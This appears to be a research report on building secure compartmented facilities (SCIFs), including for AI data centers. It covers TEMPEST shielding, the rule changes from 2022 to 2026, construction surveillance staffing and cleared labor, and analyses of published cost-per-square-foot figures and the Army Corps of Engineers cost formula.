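The rule of thumb works only if the pipe is narrow enough. A two-inch pipe has a cutoff of about 3.5 GHz, so a 10 GHz signal travels through it no matter how long the pipe is. The builder must also join the pipe to the shield all the way around, or signals will leak through the gap and along the outside of the metal.

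An air duct needs a much larger opening, so the builder fills it with a metal honeycomb. Each cell is a short waveguide, and together they let through a useful amount of air. If the cells are a quarter inch across and one inch deep, the formula gives about 119 dB of attenuation per cell at 10 GHz. The whole panel attenuates somewhat less because the leakage through many cells adds up. Lynch and Heup describe steel or brass panels, readily available in sizes up to two by three feet. In a large duct, waveguides can also keep intruders out, so the owner may not need man bars. But the honeycomb obstructs airflow, so a hall that relies on air cooling would need many panels or stronger fans.

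Water cooling reduces the amount of air a room needs, but water-filled pipes let lower radio frequencies through the shield than air-filled ones do. Water slows radio waves, which shortens their wavelength and lowers a pipe's cutoff frequency by a factor of about nine. The half-inch pipe that blocks 10 GHz when filled with air would have a cutoff of only about 1.6 GHz when filled with water. The water also absorbs radio waves, strongly at 10 GHz but less so at lower frequencies, so the designer may need longer or narrower tubes. A large coolant main would have to split into many of these tubes, since a 12-inch pipe has the same cross-section as 576 half-inch pipes. For a liquid-cooled GPU hall, these pipe penetrations could be one of the more awkward parts of an NSA 94-106 enclosure.

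SCIFs with lighter shielding often rely on grounding and nonconducting sections instead. These reduce signals traveling along the metal but don't stop radio waves from passing through the opening.

### Why late instructions cost so much

The TEMPEST authority often makes its decision about shielding later than the designer needs it. Adamo Security points out that the form listing a project's security requirements for the contractor has only a yes-or-no box for TEMPEST. The authority determines the details in a separate review, based on floor plans, equipment lists and the site's location. A Navy chart of the approval process lists 60 days for the initial concept, 90 to 120 days for the construction security plan, and three question marks for the TEMPEST review.

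One reason for delay is a shortage of TEMPEST authorities. Phil Chance, president of the consulting firm Adamo Security Group, has worked on hundreds of SCIF projects but has communicated directly with only one TEMPEST authority. He finds the authorities' advice inconsistent from project to project. He exaggerates when he complains that all the government's guidance is more than 25 years old. Lynch and Heup list a shielding guideline from 2010 and one on red and black equipment from 2014, but both are for official use only, so a contractor can't simply look them up.

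A late shielding requirement can affect several parts of the building at once. To add foil, workers have to remove the inner layer of wallboard, seal the new seams and replace the wallboard. Honeycomb vents increase the resistance to airflow, so the engineer may have to choose larger fans or ducts. Filters take up wall space near where the power enters. If the authority asks for a metal room, the designer has to fit it inside walls that may already exist. Adamo Security warns that an unexpected demand for waveguides in the ventilation system can cause long delays or a complete redesign. The company sells advice on avoiding such problems, but its account is plausible.

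Government budgeting makes late changes a bigger problem. Lynch and Heup say that military construction budgets lock three years before construction starts. In response, the Navy's construction command assumes that shielding will be required, and from fiscal year 2025 onward its planners must budget for radio-frequency countermeasures in every room with a classified network. This avoids some redesigns, but it also means shielding rooms that a case-by-case review might have exempted.

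### How the rules have changed since 2022

Until late 2022, TEMPEST authorities decided project by project whether a SCIF needed shielding. On November 28 that year, the Defense Intelligence Agency issued a memorandum requiring radio-frequency countermeasures in all SCIFs from the start of 2023. It withdrew the memorandum four days later because of what Lynch and Heup call "conflicting language." According to Chance, the agency still told planners to allow for shielding in future SCIFs.

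The Navy's intelligence security office issued its own shielding directive on January 30, 2023, and the U.S. Navy (2023) repeated the requirement in a message to all commands on July 28. Every new Navy SCIF must have an approved shielding product on its walls, floors, ceilings, windows and doors. Existing SCIFs must add one when the Defense Intelligence Agency updates their TEMPEST reviews. The rule also covers the Marine Corps and, according to Chance, SCIFs that support Navy missions, so it can apply to a contractor's building.

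The Navy justified the change by citing technical threats that had grown over the previous five years. Chance similarly explains that computers leak less energy than they did in the 1980s, but eavesdroppers now have far more sensitive receivers.

Other agencies had no equivalent rule. In November 2024, a contractors' representative complained about the lack of a government-wide TEMPEST policy, according to ISOO's *November 13 2024 NISPPAC Committee Report* (2024). Two months later, the Director of National Intelligence issued a memorandum that, as Fisher describes it, required all SCIFs in the United States to meet ICD 705 by the end of 2028. Contractors had to prepare compliance plans by the end of 2025.

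Many people in the industry connected the deadline with a new shielding rule. Area Development's *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction* said that an update to ICD 705 was under way and was expected to add radio-frequency protections. By October, *Leasing SCIF Space* (Stolley, Griffin and Gilmore, 2025), an alert from the law firm Holland & Knight, said the government had already made the update. It told landlords that SCIFs now needed shielding in their walls, ceilings and doors, and that many existing ones would require a complete rebuild. Davis Construction's guide likewise attributes its 40 dB target to "new ICD 705 guidelines," but ends by calling the changes "upcoming."

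The official minutes contradict the claim that a new rule was in force. In May 2025, ODNI told the advisory committee that it planned to revise all 14 chapters of the Technical Specifications. In March 2026, a contractors' representative still expected a new version of the accompanying standard, according to ISOO's *National Industrial Security Program Policy Advisory Committee (NISPPAC) Meeting Minutes* (2026). Stolley and colleagues seem to have mistaken a planned revision for a finished one.

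On May 4, 2026, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center withdrew the requirement for compliance plans. Cushman & Wakefield, a real estate firm that advises government contractors, reports that there is no longer a uniform deadline and that individual programs and sponsors increasingly set the pace of upgrades. Fisher, writing in July 2026, still gives the end of 2028 as the deadline and does not mention the withdrawal. Withdrawing the requirement would not necessarily cancel the deadline, so its formal status is uncertain. This uncertainty matters mainly to owners of older SCIFs, because new ones have to meet the current standard from the start.

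In mid-2026, a new Navy or Marine Corps SCIF needed shielding on its whole perimeter. For other new SCIFs, version 1.5.1 of the Technical Specifications still applied, and shielding was required if the TEMPEST authority recommended it and the accrediting official agreed. No government-wide rule required 40 dB, and ICD 705 did not require a room built to NSA 94-106, but a sponsor could demand either one for a particular project.

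The owner of a planned data center can't rely on that position lasting, because Cushman & Wakefield expects the revision to apply to existing SCIFs as well as new ones. Foil is easier to install before the wall is closed, so adding it now may be an inexpensive precaution. The case for building a full metal room in advance is much weaker.

Spangler and Adler argue in *Imperatives for Meeting Risk Management and Efficiencies Goals for Industry Classified Facilities* that officials require too much because they apply ICD 705 as a checklist instead of weighing the risk at each site. They suggest the resulting upgrades could cost hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but they don't show how they reached that range. In March 2026, contractors said that a TEMPEST risk assessment tool the government was developing tended to rate every scenario as high risk, which would force companies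 to overspend on retrofits. If the finished tool works that way, a remote data center could have to pay for shielding despite its distance from the fence.

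## Construction surveillance and cleared labor

Shielding keeps a computer's accidental signals inside the building, but it does much less against a device built into the wall or floor, which may have its own wire leading out. A dishonest worker could also leave a weakness for someone else to use later, such as an unsealed conduit or a stretch of wall without its steel mesh. Both are hard to find once the wallboard is up and the concrete has set. The government therefore tries to control who builds a SCIF, what materials they use and who watches them work.

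The best-known failure is the US embassy in Moscow. Construction began in 1979 with Soviet workers and materials and stopped in 1985, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cleaning the Bug House*. The Christian Science Monitor's *Snookered in Moscow* describes a $191 million building full of listening devices. Soviet workers had made its modules at a site closed to Americans, and complained about radiation when the Americans tried to X-ray the modules. In an oral history recorded by ADST, a diplomat recalls that American workers came to build the sensitive parts but gave up because nobody could clear the structure of bugs.

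Repairing the embassy could have cost more than building it did. A 1990 entry in the Congressional Record, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, gives estimates of $202 million to replace the top three floors and $270 million to tear the embassy down and rebuild it, though it calls the projections unreliable. Stansfield Turner, who ran the CIA under President Carter, had wanted only US citizens to build the embassy, and wanted them to take lie-detector tests when they came home. In Time's *Getting Snookered*, he said the State and Defense departments blocked the plan. The current rules for SCIFs abroad are fairly close to what he wanted.

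### The plan and the people who enforce it

Every project needs a construction security plan, which the accrediting official normally approves before the owner awards the construction contract. The plan covers who may work on the site, how guards check workers, where materials come from and how the builder protects the drawings. A site security manager writes the plan, inspects the work and reports violations to the official within three business days.

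On a small project, someone already on site can serve as site security manager as an extra duty. The National Counterintelligence and Security Center lets the accrediting official decide whether the project is big enough to need a full-time manager, although one job advertisement, Paylocity's *Site Security Manager*, describes a dedicated manager as mandatory.

A construction surveillance technician (CST) watches the builders for hidden devices and tampering. CSTs hold Top Secret clearances and know enough about construction to notice a pipe or cable that shouldn't be there. In one job advertisement, SOC, a security contractor, asks for at least three years of experience across at least two building trades and lists concrete pours among the things to inspect. Cleared American guards control the entrances and search uncleared workers and their vehicles. Escorts accompany uncleared workers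 where the plan requires it, and the site security manager decides how many workers each escort can handle.

Cofer and Rau (2022) tell Navy construction managers in *NAVFAC Washington CM Training* that the construction contractor may not employ the site security managers, construction surveillance technicians (CSTs) or cleared guards, because that would create a conflict of interest. These workers are therefore paid from another budget or contract, and a builder's quoted price for a SCIF may not include their pay.

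### Inside and outside the United States

The rules are fairly loose inside the United States. American companies should design and build the SCIF with US citizens, but they may also employ other "US persons," chiefly permanent residents. When noncitizens do the work, the accrediting official must ensure that the plan includes safeguards. Ordinary builders need no clearance. According to the Department of Defense, alarm installers on military projects must be US citizens who have passed a trustworthiness check.

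Abroad, the requirements depend on how likely local intelligence services are to attempt technical spying. The State Department rates this threat for each location, and the ratings produce three categories. Category I covers vulnerable buildings where the threat is high or critical, Category II covers less vulnerable buildings where it is high, and Category III covers places where it is low or medium.

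| | Inside the US | Abroad, Category III | Abroad, Categories I and II |
|---|---|---|---|
| General construction | US companies, with citizens or other US persons | US companies and citizens | US companies and citizens |
| Finish work, such as closing walls and painting | No clearance | Secret clearance | Top Secret clearance |
| Surveillance by CSTs | If the accrediting official requires it | From the start of the SCIF or its major utilities | Also covers earlier work on adjacent public or office areas |
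| Site guards | Optional | Mandatory | Mandatory |

As an exception, the accrediting official may let foreign companies do the general construction on a military base abroad. An owner can also do without CSTs by hiring only builders with Top Secret clearances, which in effect means paying more for every builder instead of paying a smaller number of people to watch them.

Cofer and Rau say that projects inside the United States normally need neither CSTs nor cleared guards. But ClearanceJobs' *Construction Surveillance Technician* advertises for CSTs at an air base in Wyoming, and GDIT's *Construction Surveillance Technician I* does so in Rapid City, South Dakota. The State Department has also sought them for its own domestic buildings, in *Construction Surveillance Technician (CST) Services*. Agencies therefore sometimes want surveillance on domestic projects, though these examples don't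 show how often.

### Protecting the materials

Outside the United States, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center lets builders ship materials as ordinary freight if someone inspects them at the site before use. Materials that can't be inspected there must travel with a courier at all times or in a tamper-evident container. If the courier loses sight of a shipment, the builder can't use it in the SCIF.

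Materials then go into a secure storage area, which can be a solidly built locked room or an alarmed shipping container. Guards or other Americans with at least a Secret clearance control the area.

Cleared Americans may also pick some of the SCIF's materials at random from the building's general stock. They may take up to 35 percent of the stock in Category III countries and 25 percent in the other two categories, or more if each item can be inspected. Random selection helps because a hostile supplier doesn't know which sheet of wallboard will end up in the SCIF. The limits presumably exist because this protection weakens as the SCIF takes more of the stock.

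These shipping and selection rules do not apply automatically inside the United States. Cofer and Rau say only that materials meant for a SCIF "may have to" go into secure storage, or arrive early enough for the site security manager to inspect them.

### What the Army's observation levels measure

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' *Sensitive Compartmented Information Facilities (SCIF) Costing Guidance* (2012), a bulletin for people who prepare military construction budgets, gives a "CST observation level" of 25 percent for threat Category I, 12.5 percent for Category II and 9 percent for Category III.

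The bulletin doesn't define the term, and it expands CST as "Construction Security Team." It refers to three passages in version 1.2 of the Technical Specifications. The passages with the same numbers in version 1.5.1 describe the threat categories, security staff and site rules, but give no observation percentages.

The percentages are probably ratios of observers to workers, with 25 percent meaning one observer for every four workers, 12.5 percent one for every eight, and 9 percent about one for every eleven. A security planner might well choose ratios like these.

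The percentages could instead mean the share of the working day when a CST is watching. Surveillance would then cost far less on a big site, because one technician who watches for a quarter of the day costs the same whether the crew has ten workers or a hundred. The bulletin's cost factors for security administration don't show which reading is right, since they less than double between the lowest and highest levels while the percentages nearly triple.

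The Corps also uses the 9 percent level, the lowest on the form, in its sample budget for a project in the United States, although the threat categories apply only abroad. A domestic budget based on the form may therefore include money for CSTs that the project will not hire.

### From observer hours to dollars

If the observation level is a ratio of observers to workers, the cost of surveillance is:

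surveillance cost = crew size × hours on site × observation level × hourly rate

SOC advertises $25 to $37 an hour for a CST in Hawaii, and a listing in ZipRecruiter's *Construction Surveillance Jobs* (2026) offers $23.75 to $29.25 in Washington, DC. The employer charges the customer more than the wage. Coastal International Security's *Authorized Federal Supply Schedule Catalog/Price List* (2015) has no rate for CSTs, but its hourly prices for guards include payroll taxes, benefits, background checks, 120 hours of initial training, and an hour and a half of relief and preparation time for each eight-hour shift. A rough assumption for the billed CST rate is $62 an hour, twice the middle of SOC's range.

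The table applies that rate to a 5,000-square-foot office and a 100,000-square-foot data center with 50 megawatts of capacity. The crew sizes and durations are invented, and the calculations use a 40-hour work week for everyone.

| | Office | Data center |
|---|---|---|
| Average crew | 10 | 500 |
| Duration | 26 weeks | 78 weeks |
| Worker-hours | 10,400 | 1,560,000 |
| Cost at 9 percent | $58,000 ($12 per square foot) | $8.7 million ($87 per square foot) |
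| Cost at 12.5 percent | $81,000 ($16 per square foot) | $12.1 million ($121 per square foot) |
| Cost at 25 percent | $161,000 ($32 per square foot) | $24.2 million ($242 per square foot) |

Surveillance costs about 7.5 times as much per square foot in the data center because each square foot takes 7.5 times as many hours to build. If the owner doubles the power in the same shell, and the extra electrical and cooling work raises the average crew to 900, the surveillance cost at the 9 percent level rises from $8.7 million to $15.7 million.

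The National Counterintelligence and Security Center mentions square footage and project scope as bases for deciding how many construction surveillance technicians (CSTs) a new SCIF abroad needs. Square footage works well enough for offices, which probably take similar amounts of labor per square foot, but it could badly underestimate the number needed for a data center.

The formula may also overestimate the cost for a large crew, because one technician can watch many people in an open hall, at least before the racks go in. Ten people in a suite of small rooms may need several observers. A small project may also pay for more hours than the formula gives, because a site can't hire a fraction of a technician.

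### Delays, hiring and travel

Lost working time can cost as much as the observers. If each of the 500 workers spends half an hour of an eight-hour shift waiting for searches or escorts, the owner pays for 97,500 idle hours over the project. At an assumed $100 an hour for skilled labor, including overhead, that comes to $9.75 million, more than surveillance at the 9 percent level. Speeding up the gate might therefore save more money than cutting security staff.

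Hiring restrictions can affect the pay of every worker. Adamo Security's *The top factors and applications that increase the price* says citizenship requirements shrink the pool of workers and affect price and schedule, but it gives no percentage. If the restrictions raised labor costs by 10 percent across the hypothetical data center, they would add $15.6 million. The actual increase might be much smaller in the United States, where permanent residents can work on the project, and much larger for a job that needs hundreds of electricians with Top Secret clearances.

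Travel makes surveillance abroad more expensive. The Corps tells planners to allow for travel costs when no suitable Americans live within 50 miles of the site. Lodging and meals cost money on days off too, so at a hypothetical $200 a day they would add $1,400 to a technician's weekly cost of $2,480, or 56 percent. A remote data center in the United States could face the same expense if no cleared technicians live nearby.

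### Electricians and pipefitters on a data center

Under the domestic rules, most of the workers who ordinarily build data centers could build the hall. Electricians and pipefitters would have to be citizens or other US persons, but they would not need clearances. Without CSTs, the main security staff might be a site security manager and some people to check identities and run the gate. A full-time manager at $100 an hour would cost $312,000 over 78 weeks, or about $3 per square foot.

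An accrediting official might still want surveillance, since the proposed SL5 standard is for models that the most capable governments would try to steal. Finding enough technicians could then be harder than paying them. A campus with 3,000 workers would need 270 CSTs at 9 percent and 750 at 25 percent. SOC asks for an active clearance, a polygraph, government-approved training and experience in the trades, and few people are likely to have all four.

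The owner could reduce this cost by limiting surveillance to work that affects the SCIF. Crews can clear the land and build the generator yard, substation and cooling plant under ordinary site rules if these are outside the secure perimeter. Crews also build the foundations and structural steel before the perimeter is closed, but a CST may need to watch them pour the floor slab, which is hard to inspect afterward. If only a third of the worker-hours needed surveillance, the cost at the 9 percent level would fall to $2.9 million, or $29 per square foot.

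A cautious official might divide the remaining work by following the rules for SCIFs abroad. Under those rules, uncleared workers may install major utilities and feeder lines while CSTs watch, especially where the lines cross the perimeter and when crews fill the trenches. Cleared workers do the finish work. The Department of Defense counts wallboard, flooring, painting, light fixtures and air diffusers as finish work, but its list omits the heavy power distribution and coolant pipes that fill a data hall. Treating those as finish work would require clearances for some of the largest crews on the site, while treating them as utilities would let uncleared electricians and pipefitters install them under observation.

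Photographs can replace some later inspections. The Department of Defense recommends photographing studs, insulation, shielding and ducts before other work covers them. Photographs are cheap and help the official approve the SCIF, but they are a weak substitute for a construction surveillance technician (CST) because they show only what the photographer noticed.

Data center builders could prefabricate power and cooling equipment, which would move labor off site and leave fewer workers to watch at the hall. But the Moscow embassy shows the danger of accepting modules from a factory that nobody could inspect. SOC's technicians may have to inspect prefabricated materials off site, including at night and on weekends, so some of the surveillance cost would move to the factory.

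If part of a SCIF is operating while crews build the next phase, the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires barriers that keep the crews from entering or seeing the operating area. An owner who plans to add capacity over several years could make each hall a separate SCIF, so that uncleared crews can finish a new hall before it holds anything classified. Each hall would then need its own perimeter, primary door and alarm system, but those would probably cost less than escorting hundreds of workers through an operating SCIF.

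## Published prices per square foot and where they come from

Builders and brokers usually publish one gross price per square foot, often without describing the building, and seldom price walls, shielding and surveillance separately. Many of them sell something that looks like better value when SCIFs are expensive.

### The $350 to $1,000 range

The most familiar range comes from an article in the first quarter of 2025 in Area Development, a magazine for executives who choose business locations. The article names no author and gives no source or list of projects for the price. It also does not specify whether the price includes the building itself, furniture or electronics.

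The article's wording is also loose. In the text, the cost "can average anywhere between" $350 and $1,000, so an individual SCIF could fall outside the range, but a caption calls $1,000 the upper-end cost. The range probably doesn't allow for shielding in every SCIF, because the article gives it as the price before the expected rule revision.

The figures may come from JLL, a large commercial real estate firm that manages construction projects and finds offices for defense contractors. In December 2025, JLL published a guide with the same title as the magazine article, *Navigating the New Era of SCIF Construction*. The article also advises defense contractors to hire experienced consultants. But the guide appeared more than eight months after the article, and the shared title doesn't prove that JLL supplied the figures. Even if it did, the projects behind them would still be unknown.

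Pulse's *SCIF buildout integrator market in 2027*, an anonymous web page, repeats the range without a source and claims that costs "have ballooned" to it, although the magazine had printed the same numbers in early 2025. Area Development warned that accreditation could come to take 24 to 36 months, but Pulse presents this forecast as fact, stating that accreditation already takes up to 36. Pulse also describes how builders set their prices in the twelve months after May 2026, a period that isn't over. The site covers unrelated topics as well, including Hooters franchises and travel pillows. The two publications are probably only one source for the range.

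### Other published prices

The oldest of these prices dates from April 2005, when Michael Creaney, an executive at a Baltimore contractor, told the Associated Press (2005) that a basic drywall SCIF cost double the $30 to $35 per square foot of conventional office space, or $60 to $70. The highest-security enclosure, a SCIF within a SCIF, could cost $300 per square foot. These prices were for work under the rules that preceded ICD 705.

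Westway Workplace's press release *SCIF As A Service Throughout The United States* (2021) puts the average SCIF construction cost at $500 to $1,200 per square foot and calls this excessive for small contractors, but it cites no projects. Westway sells access to shared SCIF space, so a high construction price makes its service more attractive.

Adamo Security gives the most useful figures because it breaks them down by size. In 2024 it advised customers to budget at least $900 per square foot for a SCIF of less than 200 square feet, and it had seen prices as high as $1,800. A SCIF of 8,000 square feet could cost less than $300 per square foot. Work in existing buildings averaged $600 to $750 per square foot. Adamo lists design, project management, oversight, alarms and access control among the costs of every SCIF, so its prices presumably include them. It treats TEMPEST measures as a possible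 extra and doesn't mention furniture or computers.

During the shortages that followed the pandemic, Adamo recommended a minimum of $1,500 per square foot for a very small SCIF. By 2024 it had cut that figure by 40 percent, although it describes only a slight drop in material prices. Builders may have been charging for the risk of delay as well as for materials. Westway's range dates from the same period, so it is a poor guide to 2026 prices.

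Unnecessary requirements can also raise the price. Adamo warns that using interior walls and doors rated STC 50 where STC 45 would do can add more than 15 percent to the total project cost. For a SCIF priced at $600 per square foot, that is more than $90 per square foot, far more than the cost of an extra layer of wallboard. Acoustic doors presumably account for much of the increase. A data hall has few interior partitions, so it should mostly avoid this expense.

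Plante Moran's *Why classified space is now essential for federal contractors* (2026) offers "a general reference" of about $500 per square foot for larger SCIFs and often more than $1,000 for small or complex ones. Plante Moran, which advises contractors on whether to build, buy or rent, tells them that every worker must be a US citizen and that the job needs cleared labor throughout. This is stricter than the actual rules for most domestic projects. If Plante Moran based its prices on such a workforce, they may be too high. *Shielding Secrets While Adding Lounges* (2026), from the property news site Bisnow, says construction frequently costs more than $500 per square foot but doesn't name a source.

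All the prices in the table are gross prices, in the dollars of the year shown.

| Source and year | Who supplied the price | Project | Price per square foot | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Associated Press, 2005 | Baltimore contractor | Basic drywall SCIF | $60–$70 | Not stated |
| | | SCIF within a SCIF | Up to $300 | Not stated |
| Westway Workplace, 2021 | Seller of shared SCIF space | "Average" SCIF | $500–$1,200 | Not stated |
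| Adamo Security, 2024 | SCIF designer and builder | Under 200 square feet | $900 or more | Apparently design, oversight, alarms and access control; TEMPEST measures may be extra |
| | | Work in an existing building | $600–$750 | Same |
| | | 8,000 square feet | Possibly under $300 | Same |
| Area Development, 2025 | Unknown, possibly JLL | Anything from a container to a whole building | $350–$1,000 | Not stated |
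| Bisnow, 2026 | Unknown | Not stated | Often over $500 | Not stated |
| Plante Moran, 2026 | Advisory firm | Larger SCIF | About $500 | Possibly cleared labor and shielding |
| | | Small or complex SCIF | Often over $1,000 | Same |

None of these sources prices shielding or construction surveillance technicians separately, and none mentions furniture, which can be a large part of an office budget.

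### Why small SCIFs cost more per square foot

Builders agree that the price per square foot falls as a SCIF gets larger. Adamo explains that halving a 600-square-foot SCIF does not halve its cost, because the smaller one still needs an alarm system, a soundproof door and someone to manage the project. *The Cost to Build a SCIF or SAPF*, from another builder, Strategic Solutions Unlimited, makes the same point with SCIFs of 900 and 1,800 square feet. Its list of fixed costs and its advice to customers are so close to Adamo's that the two accounts may not be independent. It overstates the point by claiming that the fixed costs are the same in a shipping container as in a massive building, since a larger space usually needs more alarm sensors.

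Adamo's prices allow a rough estimate of the fixed cost. Suppose that a 200-square-foot SCIF costs $900 per square foot and an 8,000-square-foot one costs $300. The totals are $180,000 and $2.4 million, and a straight line through them gives:

total cost = $123,000 + $285 × floor area in square feet

The fixed $123,000 is 68 percent of the small SCIF's cost but only 5 percent of the large one's. Most of the savings from size are therefore reached by 8,000 square feet, and a much larger SCIF of the same kind would still cost about $285 per square foot.

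The line fits Adamo's average price poorly, reaching $600 to $750 per square foot only for rooms of about 265 to 390 square feet. Adamo's typical customer may build rooms that small, but the company also says prices depend on whether the project can reuse a building's existing mechanical, electrical and plumbing systems, and whether it needs backup power. The $300 price could be for a large, simple suite in a building that already has adequate cooling.

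Bryan Construction's *How to Build a SCIF* is based on more experience with large projects. The company has built more than 100 SCIFs since 1998 and nearly 1.7 million square feet of classified space. If all that space were in 100 SCIFs, they would average about 17,000 square feet, a sixth the size of a 100,000-square-foot data hall. *How to Build a SCIF* also reports that larger facilities cost less per square foot, but it gives no prices. It encourages customers to lease more space than they currently need.

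None of these builders publishes a price for a data hall. Area Development defines a SCIF as "a secure room or data center," but its range can't be the gross price of a large GPU data center. The hypothetical 50-megawatt building discussed earlier costs $5,000 per square foot, five times the top of that range, without any SCIF requirements.

### Comparison with an ordinary office

JLL also publishes office prices. *Geopolitical headwinds and structural labor constraints reshape North America office fit-out costs* (Mirkowski, 2026) reports an average of $295 per square foot for a medium-quality office across 50 cities in the United States and Canada. A basic office costs about $255 and a high-specification one about $355. These fit-out prices cover the work that turns an empty floor into a usable office, but not the structure of the building. GlobeSt's *Technical workplace requirements push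 office fit-out costs up 10%* (2026) reports that costs rose about 10 percent over the past year, so the medium-quality average for 2025 was probably near $268.

The table shows the premium ratio that each office price gives for the two ends of Area Development's range.

| Office baseline | Price per square foot | Ratio for a $350 SCIF | Ratio for a $1,000 SCIF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium quality, 2025 (estimated) | $268 | 0.31 | 2.73 |
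| Basic, 2026 | $255 | 0.37 | 2.92 |
| Medium quality, 2026 | $295 | 0.19 | 2.39 |
| High specification, 2026 | $355 | −0.01 | 1.82 |

The 2025 office price is the closest match in time and gives an increment of $82 to $732 per square foot. For a 5,000-square-foot suite, that is about $410,000 to $3.7 million, a range too wide to be much use for budgeting.

Neither the $350 nor the $1,000 price isolates the cost of the SCIF rules. The $350 SCIF is slightly cheaper than a high-specification office, and since security requirements don't make construction cheaper, the two prices must cover different standards of finish or amounts of work. The $1,000 SCIF may be a very small room. An ordinary meeting room of the same size would probably also cost more per square foot than a whole office floor, so part of the apparent premium may be due to size.

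Electronics could distort the ratios as well. Security, IT and audiovisual systems make up 10 percent of JLL's office price. If the SCIF range leaves them out, the comparable 2025 office price is about $241, and the ratios rise to 0.45 and 3.14.

Creaney's comparison avoids some of these problems because one contractor priced both kinds of space. His basic SCIF had a premium ratio of 1, and his most secure enclosure had a ratio of roughly 8 to 9. His dollar amounts are no longer useful. JLL's office price is about nine times his, but consumer prices have less than doubled since 2005, so he must have been pricing a much simpler office.

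His ratio for the basic SCIF has held up better. Doubling JLL's office price gives $536 for 2025 and $590 for 2026, both between Plante Moran's $500 for larger SCIFs and the low end of Adamo's $600 to $750 average. A premium of around 100 percent is therefore plausible for an office SCIF of moderate size, although the only evidence is a few companies' unsupported figures.

Fisher says a SCIF costs "several times" as much as a traditional office, which implies a higher premium. If "several" means at least three, a SCIF would cost $885 or more per square foot, based on JLL's 2026 average. That is plausible for a small or complex SCIF but well above the trade figures for larger ones. Fisher says a finished SCIF keeps radio signals in, so he may mean fully shielded rooms. He manages security at Honeywell Aerospace and wrote for the Security Industry Association, whose members sell security equipment.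 His article contains no project data.

### Why better figures are scarce

Secrecy is part of the explanation. In JLL's *Secure rooms*, Chris Gordon, who ran the firm's project management business in the Americas, says his staff may not even mention the location of a government SCIF. They use bland names such as "the controlled area." Anna Shaffer, a JLL broker, told Bisnow that leases usually avoid the word SCIF, though both sides know what the tenant will use the space for. A search of leases or building permits for SCIFs would miss many of them.

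Even accurate landlord accounts may show only part of what a SCIF cost, because landlords commonly give tenants an allowance for fitting out an office and the tenant pays the rest. According to COPT Defense's *Citi Global Property CEO Conference* (2025), a presentation to investors, defense contractors with SCIFs contribute up to twice the usual market allowance themselves. If a landlord contributed $100 per square foot and the tenant added $200, the landlord's accounts would show a third of the cost. COPT doesn't publish the dollar amounts, and it has a reason to emphasize tenants' spending, since tenants who have paid for a SCIF are less likely to move out.

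Many projects also combine secure and ordinary space. Foerschler, writing for the Society of American Military Engineers, describes a headquarters at Scott Air Force Base in Illinois with 41,000 square feet of secure space out of 165,000. Suppose the secure part had cost $1,000 per square foot and the rest $400. The building would average about $550 per square foot, and using that figure as the price of a SCIF would understate it by 45 percent.

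Designers can also change a SCIF's price by moving its boundary. Bisnow reports that they now put bathrooms and kitchens outside the SCIF because of new plumbing rules. The tenant still pays for those rooms, but their cost may no longer count toward the price of the secure space.

The White House Situation Room is an extreme case of mixed work. Long (2023), in *Inside the White House Situation Room, fresh off a $50 million facelift*, describes a complex of 5,500 square feet, so the work cost about $9,100 per square foot, nine times the top of Area Development's range. Tausche's *White House completes $50 million revamp of high-security Situation Room* explains some of the difference. Workers dug five feet into the ground to remove concrete and cables, stripped the walls to the studs and installed new technology, and the contractors all needed some level of clearance. Without a breakdown,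 nobody can separate the cost of the SCIF requirements from the cost of the excavation and electronics.

The U.S. Army Corps of Engineers' cost factors are more specific than trade prices, but they are planning assumptions, not records of what builders charged.

COPT also owns data center shells, which are buildings that the tenant equips. It reports in its presentation that the government has invested "multiples of full cost" in the shells it leases in San Antonio. But any tenant of an empty shell has to pay for power and cooling equipment, whether or not it needs a SCIF, and COPT doesn't separate the cost of security from the rest.

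## The Army Corps of Engineers cost formula

In October 2012 the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers published a formula for budgeting SCIFs in Engineering and Construction Bulletin 2012-29, which also lists observation levels for construction surveillance. Unlike most trade prices, the formula's results exclude the cost of the ordinary building and list the costs of construction work and security staff separately.

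The Corps wrote the formula for planners filling in DD Form 1391, which the military uses to itemize a construction project's cost for Congress. At that stage, planners may know little more than the SCIF's size and location. The Corps told them to prepare a detailed estimate once the project had a construction security plan.

### How the formula works

The planner answers five questions about the SCIF: its size, the threat from technical spying, whether it needs shielding, where it is, and whether suitable American security staff live nearby. Each answer has one factor for construction and another for security administration. The planner adds up each set of factors and multiplies the sums by the baseline, which is the cost per square foot of a general administrative building:

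construction increment = sum of construction factors × baseline

security increment = sum of security factors × baseline

The Corps does not define security administration but expects a separate services contract to cover it. The cost presumably includes site security managers, construction surveillance technicians (CSTs) and guards.

These are the factors for a SCIF in the continental United States:

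| Attribute | Choice | Construction | Security administration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size (square feet) | Up to 5,000 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| | Between 5,000 and 50,000 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| | At least 50,000 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Threat | Category III (lowest) | 0 | 0.50 |
| | Category II | 0 | 0.70 |
| | Category I (highest) | 0 | 0.90 |
| TEMPEST | No shielding | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| | Shielding | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| Location | Continental United States | 0 | 0 |
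| Labor | Continental United States | 0.10 | 0 |

The 0.30 for an unshielded SCIF pays for soundproofing. Planners can choose only one TEMPEST answer, so the 1.00 for a shielded one presumably covers soundproofing too, which leaves 0.70 for the shielding. The form has no option for a SCIF that needs neither soundproofing nor shielding, so the formula would still add 0.30 for a data hall exempt from soundproofing.

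### The Corps's example

The Corps gives the example of a 7,500-square-foot SCIF inside a 43,400-square-foot brigade headquarters in the United States. The SCIF has no shielding and is in the lowest threat category. Its construction factors are 0.40 for size, 0.30 for soundproofing and 0.10 for labor, a total of 0.80. Its security factors are 0.30 for size, 0.50 for threat and 0.10 for TEMPEST, a total of 0.90.

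With a baseline of $252.40 per square foot, the construction increment is $201.92 and the security increment is $227.16. The Corps rounds these to whole dollars and budgets $1,515,000 for construction and $1,702,500 for security. Together they equal 46 percent of the $7.0 million budgeted for the headquarters itself, although the SCIF occupies 17 percent of the floor area.

The baseline appears to come from the Army's price list for that year, the U.S. Army Corps of Engineers (USACE) *Appendix A, Part I and II (Building and Support Facilities)* (2012). The list gives $201 per square foot for a 65,000-square-foot administrative building, at prices expected in October 2014. It also has a table for adjusting prices by size, because small buildings cost more per square foot. For 7,500 square feet, the multiplier is about 1.257, which gives $253 per square foot.

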